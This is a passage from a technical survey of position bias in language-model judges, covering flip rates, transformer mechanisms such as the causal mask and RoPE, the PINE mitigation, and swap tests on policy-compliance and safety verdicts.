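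The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, while reruns changed 5.6% and 8.7% of verdicts. Roughly half of the average flip rate is therefore noise, though the share varies widely between judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar flip rates, 13.7% and 12.2%, but a rerun alone changed 11.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and only 1.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Order therefore matters much more for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

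Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict no more often after the two responses swapped places than on a rerun in the same order. It may still have a small order effect, because a small effect adds very little to the flip rate.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on both benchmarks, yet swapping the order of the responses changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. The researchers call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". A developer who tested only repeatability would have ranked Qwen 3 8B first.

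The net slot preferences range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro is not in the table because the researchers did not measure its flip rate. Models from the same developer can differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash do. The researchers found that small and cheap models generally had stronger preferences, but OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini has a preference of 0.013 and the larger GPT-5.4 has 0.083, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are almost equal at 0.045 and 0.047.

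These preferences call for some caution because they conflict with the flip rates. A preference can be at most half the flip rate, but for nine of the 17 judges it is higher. For example, Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% allows a preference of at most 0.095, which is half the reported value.

Ties might explain the conflict. MT-Bench lets the judge call a tie, and the study defines slot preference as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that "A" wins. If a tie counts as a comparison "A" did not win, a judge with no slot preference that calls ties 10% of the time would pick "A" 45% of the time and score 0.05. A real preference for the first slot could also offset the ties and make a biased judge look neutral. The flip rates and reruns don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that order affects Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

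### Model size and accuracy

The PaLM 2 results suggest that larger models flip less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction better and the other may look better than it is. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32.0% of pairs, while four releases of MiniMax's M2 series flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest of the four, M2.7, had the highest rate, so a newer release does not always flip less.

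Moving to a larger model does not always reduce flips, though. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama model on 534 JudgeBench pairs and 1,802 MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | JudgeBench flip rate | MT-Bench flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

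Increasing model size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters cut the flip rate sharply, but a further increase to 8 billion raised it on JudgeBench and left it unchanged on MT-Bench.

Random noise did not appear to affect these results. Shaik and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware and always took the most probable next token. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts for any judge, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

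This study and *Reliability without Validity* both tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used different prompts and different sets of pairs, but their flip rates are close: 37.3% and 36.7% on JudgeBench, and 17.3% and 18.9% on MT-Bench. At least for this model, flip rates seem to carry over between studies that use the same benchmark. The rates differ much more between the two benchmarks than between the two studies.

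A judge's accuracy predicts how often its verdicts flip better than its size does. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. The JudgeBench results in *Reliability without Validity* give a correlation of about −0.89 across 17 judges, with accuracy measured as chance-adjusted agreement with the correct answers.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a verdict flips on a pair with a known right answer, the judge was wrong in one of the two orders. Without ties, a judge with flip rate $f$ can therefore have an accuracy of at most $1-f/2$, averaged over both orders. This limit doesn't explain the whole pattern. Qwen3-1.7B's flip rate of 32.0% on LLMBar allows an accuracy of up to 84%, but it scored 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. A judge that can't tell which response is better has a small content margin,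 so even a weak slot advantage can decide the verdict.

### Close pairs and hard tasks

The same reasoning predicts more flips when the two responses are close in quality. Wang and colleagues grouped GPT-4's comparisons by the gap between the two responses' scores on the 10-point scale. Order often changed the verdict when the gap was one point or less, and rarely when it was three or more. These appear to be GPT-4's own scores. If so, the result mostly shows that GPT-4 flipped when it was nearly undecided.

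Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rises with the quality gap, but they calculated the gap from the same verdicts. They gave each model a win rate $w$ over its opponent, counting every flipped pair as a tie, and defined the quality gap as the distance between $w$ and one half. A flipped pair therefore pulls the measured gap toward zero. If $f$ is the flip rate, the gap can never exceed

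$$\left|w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{1-f}{2}.$$

A measured gap of 0.4 is possible only if at least 80% of the pairs were consistent, so some of the reported relationship would appear even if flips had nothing to do with quality. The comparison between Alpaca and ChatGPT as Vicuna's opponents is better evidence, because people widely regarded Alpaca as weaker for reasons unrelated to the flips.

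Shi and colleagues found almost no relationship between flips and the length of the question, the responses or the whole prompt.

A judge can have trouble telling apart two responses that differ greatly on the criterion. For example, a weak judge may find two mathematical arguments equally convincing even though only one is valid. Labels in JudgeBench reflect objective correctness, so many of its pairs contain a right answer and a wrong one. Yet 13 of the 17 judges in *Reliability without Validity* flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, where the labels reflect human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

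Some of the highest recent flip rates come from long responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) swapped the order within each pair of creative writing pieces or medical analyses and counted how often the judge chose the same slot both times.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
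| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

Across all models and prompts, the judges picked the right response only 58% of the time in creative writing and 50% of the time in medical analysis, where they did no better than guessing.

A judge that guesses at random flips on about half of the pairs, so guessing could explain GPT-5.2's 55.6% on the medical pairs. The medical percentages are consistent with a set of 90 pairs, which would give a standard error of about five points. Guessing cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% on creative writing, which requires a strong preference for one slot within each pair, though the preferred slot could differ between pairs. The same model flipped on 12.7% of pairs in the MT-Bench test from *Reliability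 without Validity*, which used a different prompt.

Length alone does not make judges flip. On creative writing, GPT-5.2 flipped more than four times as often as Kimi K2.6, although both judged the same long texts.

Flips help identify unreliable verdicts, but stable verdicts can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, Shaik and colleagues found that verdicts on stable pairs were correct only 60–69% of the time, depending on the judge. On pairs that flipped, the verdicts given in the original order were correct 47–51% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected if the judge picked a slot regardless of content and the correct answer was equally likely to be in either slot.

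The main aim of that study was to predict flips without running the second order. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations from just before it gave a verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the pair that would flip 62–85% of the time on JudgeBench. Predictions based on the gap between the judge's scores for the two options were less accurate, at 52–74%. A confident verdict can still flip, because running only one order cannot separate the effect of a response's content from the effect of its position.

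### Reasoning before the verdict

Many of the newer models in *Reliability without Validity* can reason at length before they answer, but the researchers turned this off or restricted it where they could, partly to keep the judges comparable. The low flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore do not depend on long reasoning, though they might change with it.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce flips. In the long-form tests, Qwen3-32B flipped more often with thinking enabled, and its flip rate on medical analysis rose from 21.1% to 37.8%. These results come from one model and a small set of pairs.

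*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares how much a judge's outputs differ between the two orders with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Removing the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, even when it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so reasoning made large changes after a swap more common, even where it made the average change smaller. This fits a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that written reasoning pushed their judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the judge's reasoning favors a different response after a swap, nearly all of the probability moves to that response.

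### Which slot the judge favors

Language models differ in which position they favor when judging responses. In 2023, GPT-4 tended to favor the first response and ChatGPT the second, even with the same prompt and questions. A single judge's preference can also change from task to task.

Shi and colleagues measured direction with a "preference fairness" score, which can be converted to a net slot preference. Let $n_1$ be the number of pairs on which the first slot wins twice, and $n_2$ the number on which the second slot does. Before rescaling, their score is

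$$n_2\cdot\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}-n_1\cdot\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}=n_2-n_1.$$

They then rescale it to run from −1, when the first slot wins every time, to 1, when the second does. If the rescaling only divides by the number of pairs, the net preference for the first slot is minus half the score. On that assumption, the net preference on MT-Bench is 0.16 toward the second slot for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.11 toward the second slot for Claude 3 Opus, and 0.06 toward the first slot for GPT-4o.

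Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 were both almost neutral on MT-Bench. On DevBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score converts to a lean of about 0.11 toward the second slot, while GPT-4 leaned toward the first slot by about 0.07. The DevBench figures are rougher because the judge could call ties there.

Some newer judges lean heavily toward the second slot when they compare summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries from SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and sorted the inconsistent verdicts by which slot they favored.

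| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

These counts leave out consistent pairs, so they show the direction of the flips but not how common they are. The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which each judge has its own position effect, which they estimated at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If these estimates are in log-odds, like $b$ in the earlier model, the first of two equally good summaries would win about 9% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and about 47% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

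Denney and DiGiuseppe found that a judge's documented position bias may not hold on a new task. Their judge reportedly favors the first option, but in one of their two studies it favored the second. The flips still had little effect on their final results. They combined many comparisons into a score for each political statement, and the scores from the two presentation orders correlated at 0.982. Flips that matter a great deal for a single label can largely cancel out across many comparisons.

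### Tests with identical responses

Another way to measure position bias is to show the judge the same response twice. Neither copy can be better, so any preference must come from the slot or its label. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 such pairs and allowed ties. The difference between the shares of first-slot and second-slot wins never exceeded 0.04, or two verdicts out of 50. This difference is twice the net slot preference, so the bias was at most 0.02 on the usual scale. Soumik concluded that position bias is now negligible in all five judges, probably because instruction tuning has improved.

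*Reliability without Validity* included all five models among its 21 judges and measured flip rates for three of them on pairs of different responses. On JudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 flipped on 14.6% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 21.9% and Llama 3.3 70B on 25.3%. Reruns changed 5.9% to 10.8% of their verdicts, so noise accounts for less than half of each model's flips.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A judge can notice that two texts are identical and call a tie without weighing their quality, in which case their positions don't affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that their 2023 judges always called a tie on identical answers but often flipped on answers that were only similar. A low score on identical pairs is therefore weak evidence that judges have improved since 2023.

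The same problem affects a control in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of how citations in a response influence judges. For some judges, the advantage of a response with citation-like formatting depended heavily on its position. When the researchers gave these judges identical plain responses, every verdict was a tie. They concluded that the order effect appears only when one response has citations. But the control removed the citations and also made the responses identical, so either change could explain the ties. Two different plain responses of similar quality would have been a better control.

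The researchers did not run this control on GPT-5.5, which had shown a smaller order effect. The cited response's win rate differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders, which implies a net slot preference of about 0.014 if ties were equally common in both. That figure measures only the net preference, not how many verdicts flipped.

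## Why the order of responses changes the verdict

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and refine a representation of each token, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Two parts of this design depend on the order of the text. The causal attention mask controls which tokens can draw on which others, and the position encoding records how far apart they are. Labels such as "A" and "1" can also add bias. These mechanisms explain how order can affect a verdict, but which position benefits also depends heavily on training.

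### The causal mask

In each layer, attention lets a token's representation draw on other tokens, giving each a weight. A causal mask restricts every token to itself and the tokens before it, so that a model learning to predict the next token can't copy it from the input. In a judge's prompt, the model therefore builds its representation of the first response from only the rule, the question and that response, while its representation of the second can also draw on the first.

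In the medical example, if the referring response comes second, its representation can reflect the contrast with the diagnosing response, such as the added advice to ask a pharmacist. If it comes first, its representation is the same whatever response follows. The judge can still compare the two at the end of the prompt, where all the text is visible, or in written reasoning, but only the second response's representation can include information about the other response.

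This asymmetry does not show which position should benefit, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect an advantage for early text. An early token influences the answer both directly and through every later token that attends to it, and each layer adds more of these indirect paths.

A small calculation shows the effect of order using four tokens, which stand for the rule and question, the first response, the second response and the answer position. Each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. Multiplying the attention weights across layers gives each token's share of the influence on the answer.

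| Layers | Rule and question | First response | Second response | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

After three layers, the first response has about three times the influence of the second. The last row adds residual connections, which carry part of each token's representation, here half, through a layer unchanged. They narrow the gap between the responses but can't reverse it under equal attention. They mainly increase the influence of the answer position itself.

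Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone and enough layers, nearly all the influence moves to the first token. Trained models don't behave this way. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added residual connections to the analysis and estimated their strength in each layer. These changes reduced the average gap between predicted and measured influence by about 85% across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The influence was often greater at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle.

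This pattern can arise without training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and it was still there after pretraining. However, the peak at the end is at the final token, which in a judge's prompt is the end of "The answer is:", not the second response.

A response can also have more influence on the judge without being preferred. If the diagnosing response has more influence, the judge might give more weight to its guess about a muscle strain, which could count for or against it. Chowdhury likewise does not claim that the measure of influence shows how accurately a model retrieves information.

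### Position encoding

Position encoding can pull the other way, toward recent text. One simple method subtracts a penalty $m$ from an attention score for every token of distance. In a single layer, nearby text then gets more weight, while the causal mask still builds up the influence of early text across layers. Wu and colleagues calculate that after $t$ layers, influence peaks at a distance of roughly

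$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens. With 32 layers, a penalty of 0.1 puts the peak about 300 tokens back, and a penalty of 0.01 puts it about 3,200 tokens back. If each response is 400 tokens long, the stronger penalty favors the second response and the weaker one favors the first. Changing one number can therefore reverse the direction of the bias, at least in this simplified model.

The formula also implies that response length should matter. Yet Shi and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and flips, so distance is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips in their tests.

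Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues find that RoPE also favors nearby text, but much more weakly. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, disputes the common belief that RoPE is useful because it favors nearby text. It found that Gemma 7B relied mostly on the slowest rotations, which may carry meaning, and used the fastest ones to build attention patterns tied to particular positions. A model can therefore learn to use RoPE for more than favoring nearby text.

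A language model would still have information about order without its position encoding. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traces some of that information to the causal mask. The researchers found parts of the representation whose values rise or fall steadily along the text, and linked them to biased attention.

### A preference for a label

A judge can be biased toward the token "A", whichever response it labels. Printing the labels in reverse order, with (B) before (A), distinguishes this from a bias toward the first slot. Let $s$ be the advantage of the first slot and $a$ the advantage of the letter "A", both in log-odds. If the two add, the first response has an advantage of $s+a$ in the usual prompt and $s-a$ in the reversed one. For example, measured advantages of 0.75 and 0.25 would give $s=0.50$ and $a=0.25$.

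In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) concluded that answer labels were a main cause of bias in 20 models answering multiple-choice questions. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%.

They then tried to separate the effect of the option letters from the effect of position. For each letter, they measured how often the model was right when that letter marked the correct answer, then calculated the standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with no letters. Removing the letters also changed the task, because GPT-3.5 then had to write out its chosen option. Some other models still showed a clear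 bias without letters.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, rearranged the options in five sets of multiple-choice questions and counted how many answers changed. They found that in two newer models, an option's position mattered at least as much as its letter label.

| What moved | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Options only, each keeping its letter | 12.0% | 22.7% |
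| Options, with letters in the usual order | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The two studies used different models and different measures. The standard deviation across letters measures a consistent preference, as the net slot preference does, while the share of changed answers is closer to a flip rate. If the favored position varies from question to question, the effect would therefore show up mainly in the newer study.

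With very long lists, order seems to matter more than labels. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from as many as 160 candidates favored early ones, even when the researchers reversed the index numbers. When judges compared two responses in the 2023 MT-Bench test, renaming the assistants greatly changed Claude-v1's preference but hardly changed GPT-4's, so the relative influence of order and labels can differ between judges even on the same pairs.

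### PINE: making the computation symmetric

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed the mask and the positions directly. Their method, PINE (position-invariant inference), requires no training. The user marks the parts of the prompt whose order should not matter, which for a judge are the two responses. PINE then makes two changes in every layer:

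- **Attention between responses goes both ways.** Each token can draw on the whole of the other response. Within its own response, it still sees only earlier tokens, so the model can read the words in order.
- **The responses get new positions.** When the model updates a token in one response, it treats that response as the last one and places the other before it. For text after the responses, such as the answer, it calculates how much attention each response would get without position encoding. The response with the higher score gets the nearer positions.

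The proof that order can no longer affect the output goes layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, each token's representation depends only on the token, not on its place in the prompt.
2. Suppose the representations entering a layer do not depend on the order of the responses. The attention scores without position encoding then do not depend on it either, so PINE assigns the same new positions in both orders.
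3. With the same representations, positions and access to the other response, attention gives the same result in both orders.
4. The layer's other operations handle each token separately, so the representations leaving the layer are also the same.
5. The same argument applies to every later layer, and therefore to the verdict.

Both changes are necessary. Two-way attention with the original positions would still give the model different distances in the two orders.

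PINE's guarantee covers a response that moves together with its label. An output of "A" can identify a response only if that response keeps its label. Relabeling the same response "B" changes the text of the prompt, so PINE does not rule out a preference for one of the labels.

Ties in the attention scores can also break the guarantee, because the scores then don't determine which response goes nearer. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that limited numerical precision made ties common in long lists. With 30 documents, 42% had tied scores in PINE. A judge comparing two responses has only one pair of scores at each step, so ties should be much rarer. Yoon and colleagues replaced the scores with one fixed order, such as alphabetical, which cut the running time with 30 documents by 43%.

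Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, which has 23 sets of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table compares PINE's accuracy with that of ordinary judging with the responses in random order.

| Judge | All tasks, ordinary | All tasks, PINE | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
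| Qwen1.5 7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 72.8% | 74.8% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 72.8% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 81.1% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.5% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning. On the safety pairs, which are the closest to judging against a behavior policy, Llama 3 70B fell from 69.6% to 67.7%. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked at the errors, they noticed that judges sometimes answered the user's question or used the wrong output format instead of comparing the responses, and that judges gave too much weight to helpfulness on safety prompts.

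Judging took about twice as long with PINE, and answering questions about 20 documents took about eight times as long, although the researchers had not optimized the code. Running an ordinary judge in both orders also takes about twice as long. With Llama 3 8B, averaging over orders gave an accuracy of 65.9% on all tasks and 69.0% on reasoning, while PINE gave 66.7% and 73.4%. PINE requires access to the model's internal computation, which developers usually lack when they use a commercial model through an API.

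A simpler way to make the computation symmetric is to block attention between the responses. With Llama 3 8B and no further training, one such method scored only 56.5% on reasoning. Training can apparently recover much of the lost accuracy. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned models to score each option without access to the others, and accuracy stayed within one point of that of models trained on the same data with an ordinary multiple-choice prompt. But most of their tasks were choices between short options, such as topics or tools.

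### Why an order-invariant verdict can be wrong

In the log-odds model, removing the order effect sets $b$ to zero and leaves the content margin $d$ unchanged. The verdict then no longer depends on the order of the responses, but it can still be wrong. For example, a judge that favors the diagnosing response because it sounds more confident will choose that response in both orders.

PINE lowered accuracy in some tests. On Do Not Answer, a set of requests that an assistant should refuse, Qwen1.5 4B was right 54.4% of the time with ordinary judging and 18.4% with PINE. Its verdicts had been close to guessing, and with PINE they became consistent but mostly wrong. On one of the adversarial parts of LLMBar, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 32.8% to 28.7% with PINE.

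A method that is invariant to response order can still introduce a different bias. In early tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues summed the attention to each response without dividing by its length, which replaced position bias with length bias.

Sorting the options alphabetically before the judge sees them also makes the verdict independent of the original order. Teng and colleagues trained models on lists sorted from A to Z and on lists sorted from Z to A. The two sorting orders produced equally accurate results overall, but different answers to 7.2% of questions with Gemma and 8.5% with Qwen. At least one of the two answers to each of those questions had to be wrong, even though neither depended on the original order.

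### Positional information inside reward models

A reward model normally scores one response at a time, so the order of responses doesn't affect its scores. The order of options within the user's question still can. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for sensitivity to option order in *One Bias After Another*.

In one test, the question listed four options marked A to D, and the reward model scored replies such as "The answer is B", followed by the option's text. The researchers moved the correct option through all four positions and measured how much accuracy varied. In a second test, the question listed the options in a sentence, separated by commas, and the reply gave only the answer. They compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last.

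They also looked for position in the models' internal representations. They averaged the final-layer representations of replies whose answer was at a given position, did the same for replies whose answer was elsewhere, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. For a representation $h$, they removed the part along that direction before the model calculated its score:

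$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The table shows the results on grade-school math questions, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Spread over A–D, before | Spread over A–D, after | First–last gap, before | First–last gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 16.2 |
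| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 24.3 | 19.1 |

Removing the direction changed the scores, so the models were using at least some of the positional information it carried. But the effect was large only for DeBERTa, the oldest model, and much of the bias in the others remained. On some other datasets, the gap grew slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

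In these tasks, the options were short and appeared in the user's question, and the reward model received a single reply. A pairwise judge instead compares two full-length responses. It may represent their positions along a similar direction, but the experiments did not test this.

### Architecture or training?

Wu and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and training data in small networks trained to find which of eight items matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks still did better on early positions, and more layers strengthened this bias, so it must come from the architecture. When the training data always put the match first or last, networks with position encoding did better at both ends than in the middle. Training data can therefore add a bias that the architecture alone did not produce.

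The architecture alone can't explain why similar models favor different slots. The three versions of PaLM 2 did not all favor the same slot, and neither did the Qwen1.5 judges in the PINE tests. The 4B model picked the better response 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110B model favored the first slot, with figures of 87.2% and 75.7%.

DeBERTa also complicates the causal-mask explanation. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other, yet it had the largest position bias in most of Fein and colleagues' tests. It favored the last option, while the four models with causal masks favored the first. This difference in direction fits the idea that a causal mask gives earlier text an advantage, but DeBERTa also differs from the other models in age and training data.

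Training data alone does not determine which option a model favors. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes that shared the same training data. They suspect that the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings all interact. The prompt matters too. Llama-30B avoided the letter "C" when given no worked examples but favored it when given five. The judge in the original Constitutional AI procedure also read worked examples first, so those examples could have changed its preference between (A) and (B).

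Further training can remove much of the order effect without changing a model's architecture. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on options in random order. After three passes through the data, shuffling the options changed about 6% of answers, down from 11.9% for Gemma and 20.0% for Qwen. Some sensitivity remained even though an option's position in the training data did not predict whether it was correct.

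The evidence best supports the view that the architecture makes the verdict sensitive to order, and that training largely determines how strong the effect is and which slot it favors. The task and prompt can also change which slot is favored, as Denney and DiGiuseppe saw with one judge in two studies. Some variation has no known cause. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), GPT-3.5 ran the same comparison of film summaries twice on the same day, and picked the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

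## What changes when the criterion is a written policy

Asking which response follows a written policy better is a narrower question than asking which response is better, and in many pairs neither response follows the policy better. No published swap test seems to have compared verdicts on the same pairs with and without a full written policy. The closest test covered safety verdicts, but its judges had no policy to apply, so there is only indirect evidence that the findings on general quality also apply to policy compliance.

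### Four kinds of pair

The medical rule has three parts: give general information, say when to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and do not diagnose. In the table, every response except "Yes." opens with the sentence about taking the two medicines together. In the last row, the user has added "One word only, please", and the policy has a second rule, "Follow the user's instructions about length."

| Case | One response | The other response | Correct winner | When slot could decide |
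|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one violates | Says when to ask a pharmacist | Guesses at a muscle strain and refers the user to no one | The referring response | The judge gives the violation too little weight |
| Both comply | Says when to ask a pharmacist | Says to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a few weeks | None | The judge has to choose, and little else separates the responses |
| Both violate | Says when to ask a pharmacist, but guesses at a muscle strain | Adds nothing to the opening sentence | None, unless the policy ranks the violations | The judge finds the violations about equally serious |
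| Two rules conflict | Says when to ask a pharmacist | "Yes." | None, unless the policy ranks the rules | The policy has no ranking, or the judge overlooks it |

In the first case, a violation obvious to a human reader can still produce a small content margin, as in the earlier example, and the verdict can then depend on the order of the responses.

When both responses violate the rule, one can still be better than the other. In the first row, the response that gives a diagnosis breaks two parts of the rule, while the bare opening sentence breaks only one of those two, so the opening sentence is better. In the third row, each response breaks a different part, and the rule gives no basis for ranking a missing referral against a diagnosis.

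A priority clause would settle the fourth case. The referring response should win in both slots if the medical rule outranks the length rule, and "Yes." should win in both if the ranking is reversed. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses constitutions with such clauses. The shorter of its two main versions has six principles and five priority rules. To test the clauses' effect, the researchers reversed the priority between two values and left the other clauses unchanged.

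### A forced choice between compliant responses

The log-odds model from earlier can be extended by splitting the content margin in two. Let $c$ be how much better response A seems to the judge on compliance, and let $q$ cover everything else, such as tone and length. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = c + q \pm b,$$

with a plus sign when A is first and a minus sign when it is second.

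When both responses comply, a judge that applies the rule correctly has $c = 0$. If $q$ is also zero and $b$ is 0.75, whichever response comes first gets a probability of 0.68. A hard label records this as a win for that response. A soft label of 0.68 looks the same as a mild preference for a response that follows the rule better. The 2022 Constitutional AI prompt offered only (A) and (B), so the judge could not report that both complied.

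The apparent preference can also be stable. Suppose $q = 1$ because A is friendlier. That is enough for A to win in both slots, so the verdict doesn't flip in a swap test, but A is labeled more compliant when it only had a better tone.

If a policy leads the judge to disregard tone, $q$ shrinks toward zero and the slot starts to determine the verdict. A judge that follows the policy more faithfully could therefore flip more often on pairs where both responses comply.

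Such pairs become more common as models improve. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which also reported the PaLM 2 flip rates, had people evaluate the finished assistants. Many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank, so evaluators rated each one separately as harmless or harmful. They rated 64% of responses harmless before reinforcement learning, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

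If a share $h$ of responses complies and two responses to a request are independent, the probability that exactly one complies is $2h(1-h)$. This is 46% at $h = 0.64$ and 21% at $h = 0.88$. The true share of pairs with exactly one compliant response is probably lower, because both responses often comply when the request is easy and violate the policy when it is hard.

Lee and colleagues dropped comparisons only for this evaluation. Their AI labels for harmlessness still came from a judge that compared two responses in both orders and averaged the results. Training on those labels raised the harmless rate by 24 points, so the labels contained useful information. Lee and colleagues measured position bias only on summaries, so their results don't show how often a response's position changed a harmlessness verdict.

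A detailed policy can leave many responses tied too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that set two values against each other and checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five responses complied for 76.1% of requests and all five failed for 1.1%. In one request, a user wanted to build self-defense tools. Some models refused and suggested other ways to stay safe, and others only refused. All the responses complied, though a user would probably find the ones with suggestions much more helpful.

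### Swap tests on safety verdicts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran the closest direct test. They had 11 judges decide which of two responses was safer, or call a tie, on 2,303 pairs covering areas such as misinformation and self-harm. They then swapped the order of the responses and measured how much the models' win rates changed. They also showed the judges two copies of the same response and reran the judges at temperature zero.

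In the table, a positive number means the judge favored the first slot, and a negative number the second.

| Judge | Win-rate shift, different responses (points) | Net wins, identical responses (points) | Votes changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +18 | +9 | 4.2% |
| Command R Plus | +13 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | +4 | +64 | 0.3% |
| Command R | 0 | −36 | 1.6% |
| Mistral 8x7B | −1 | +1 | 0.0% |
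| GPT-4 Turbo | −4 | +5 | 5.7% |
| Mistral Large | −12 | 0 | 0.5% |
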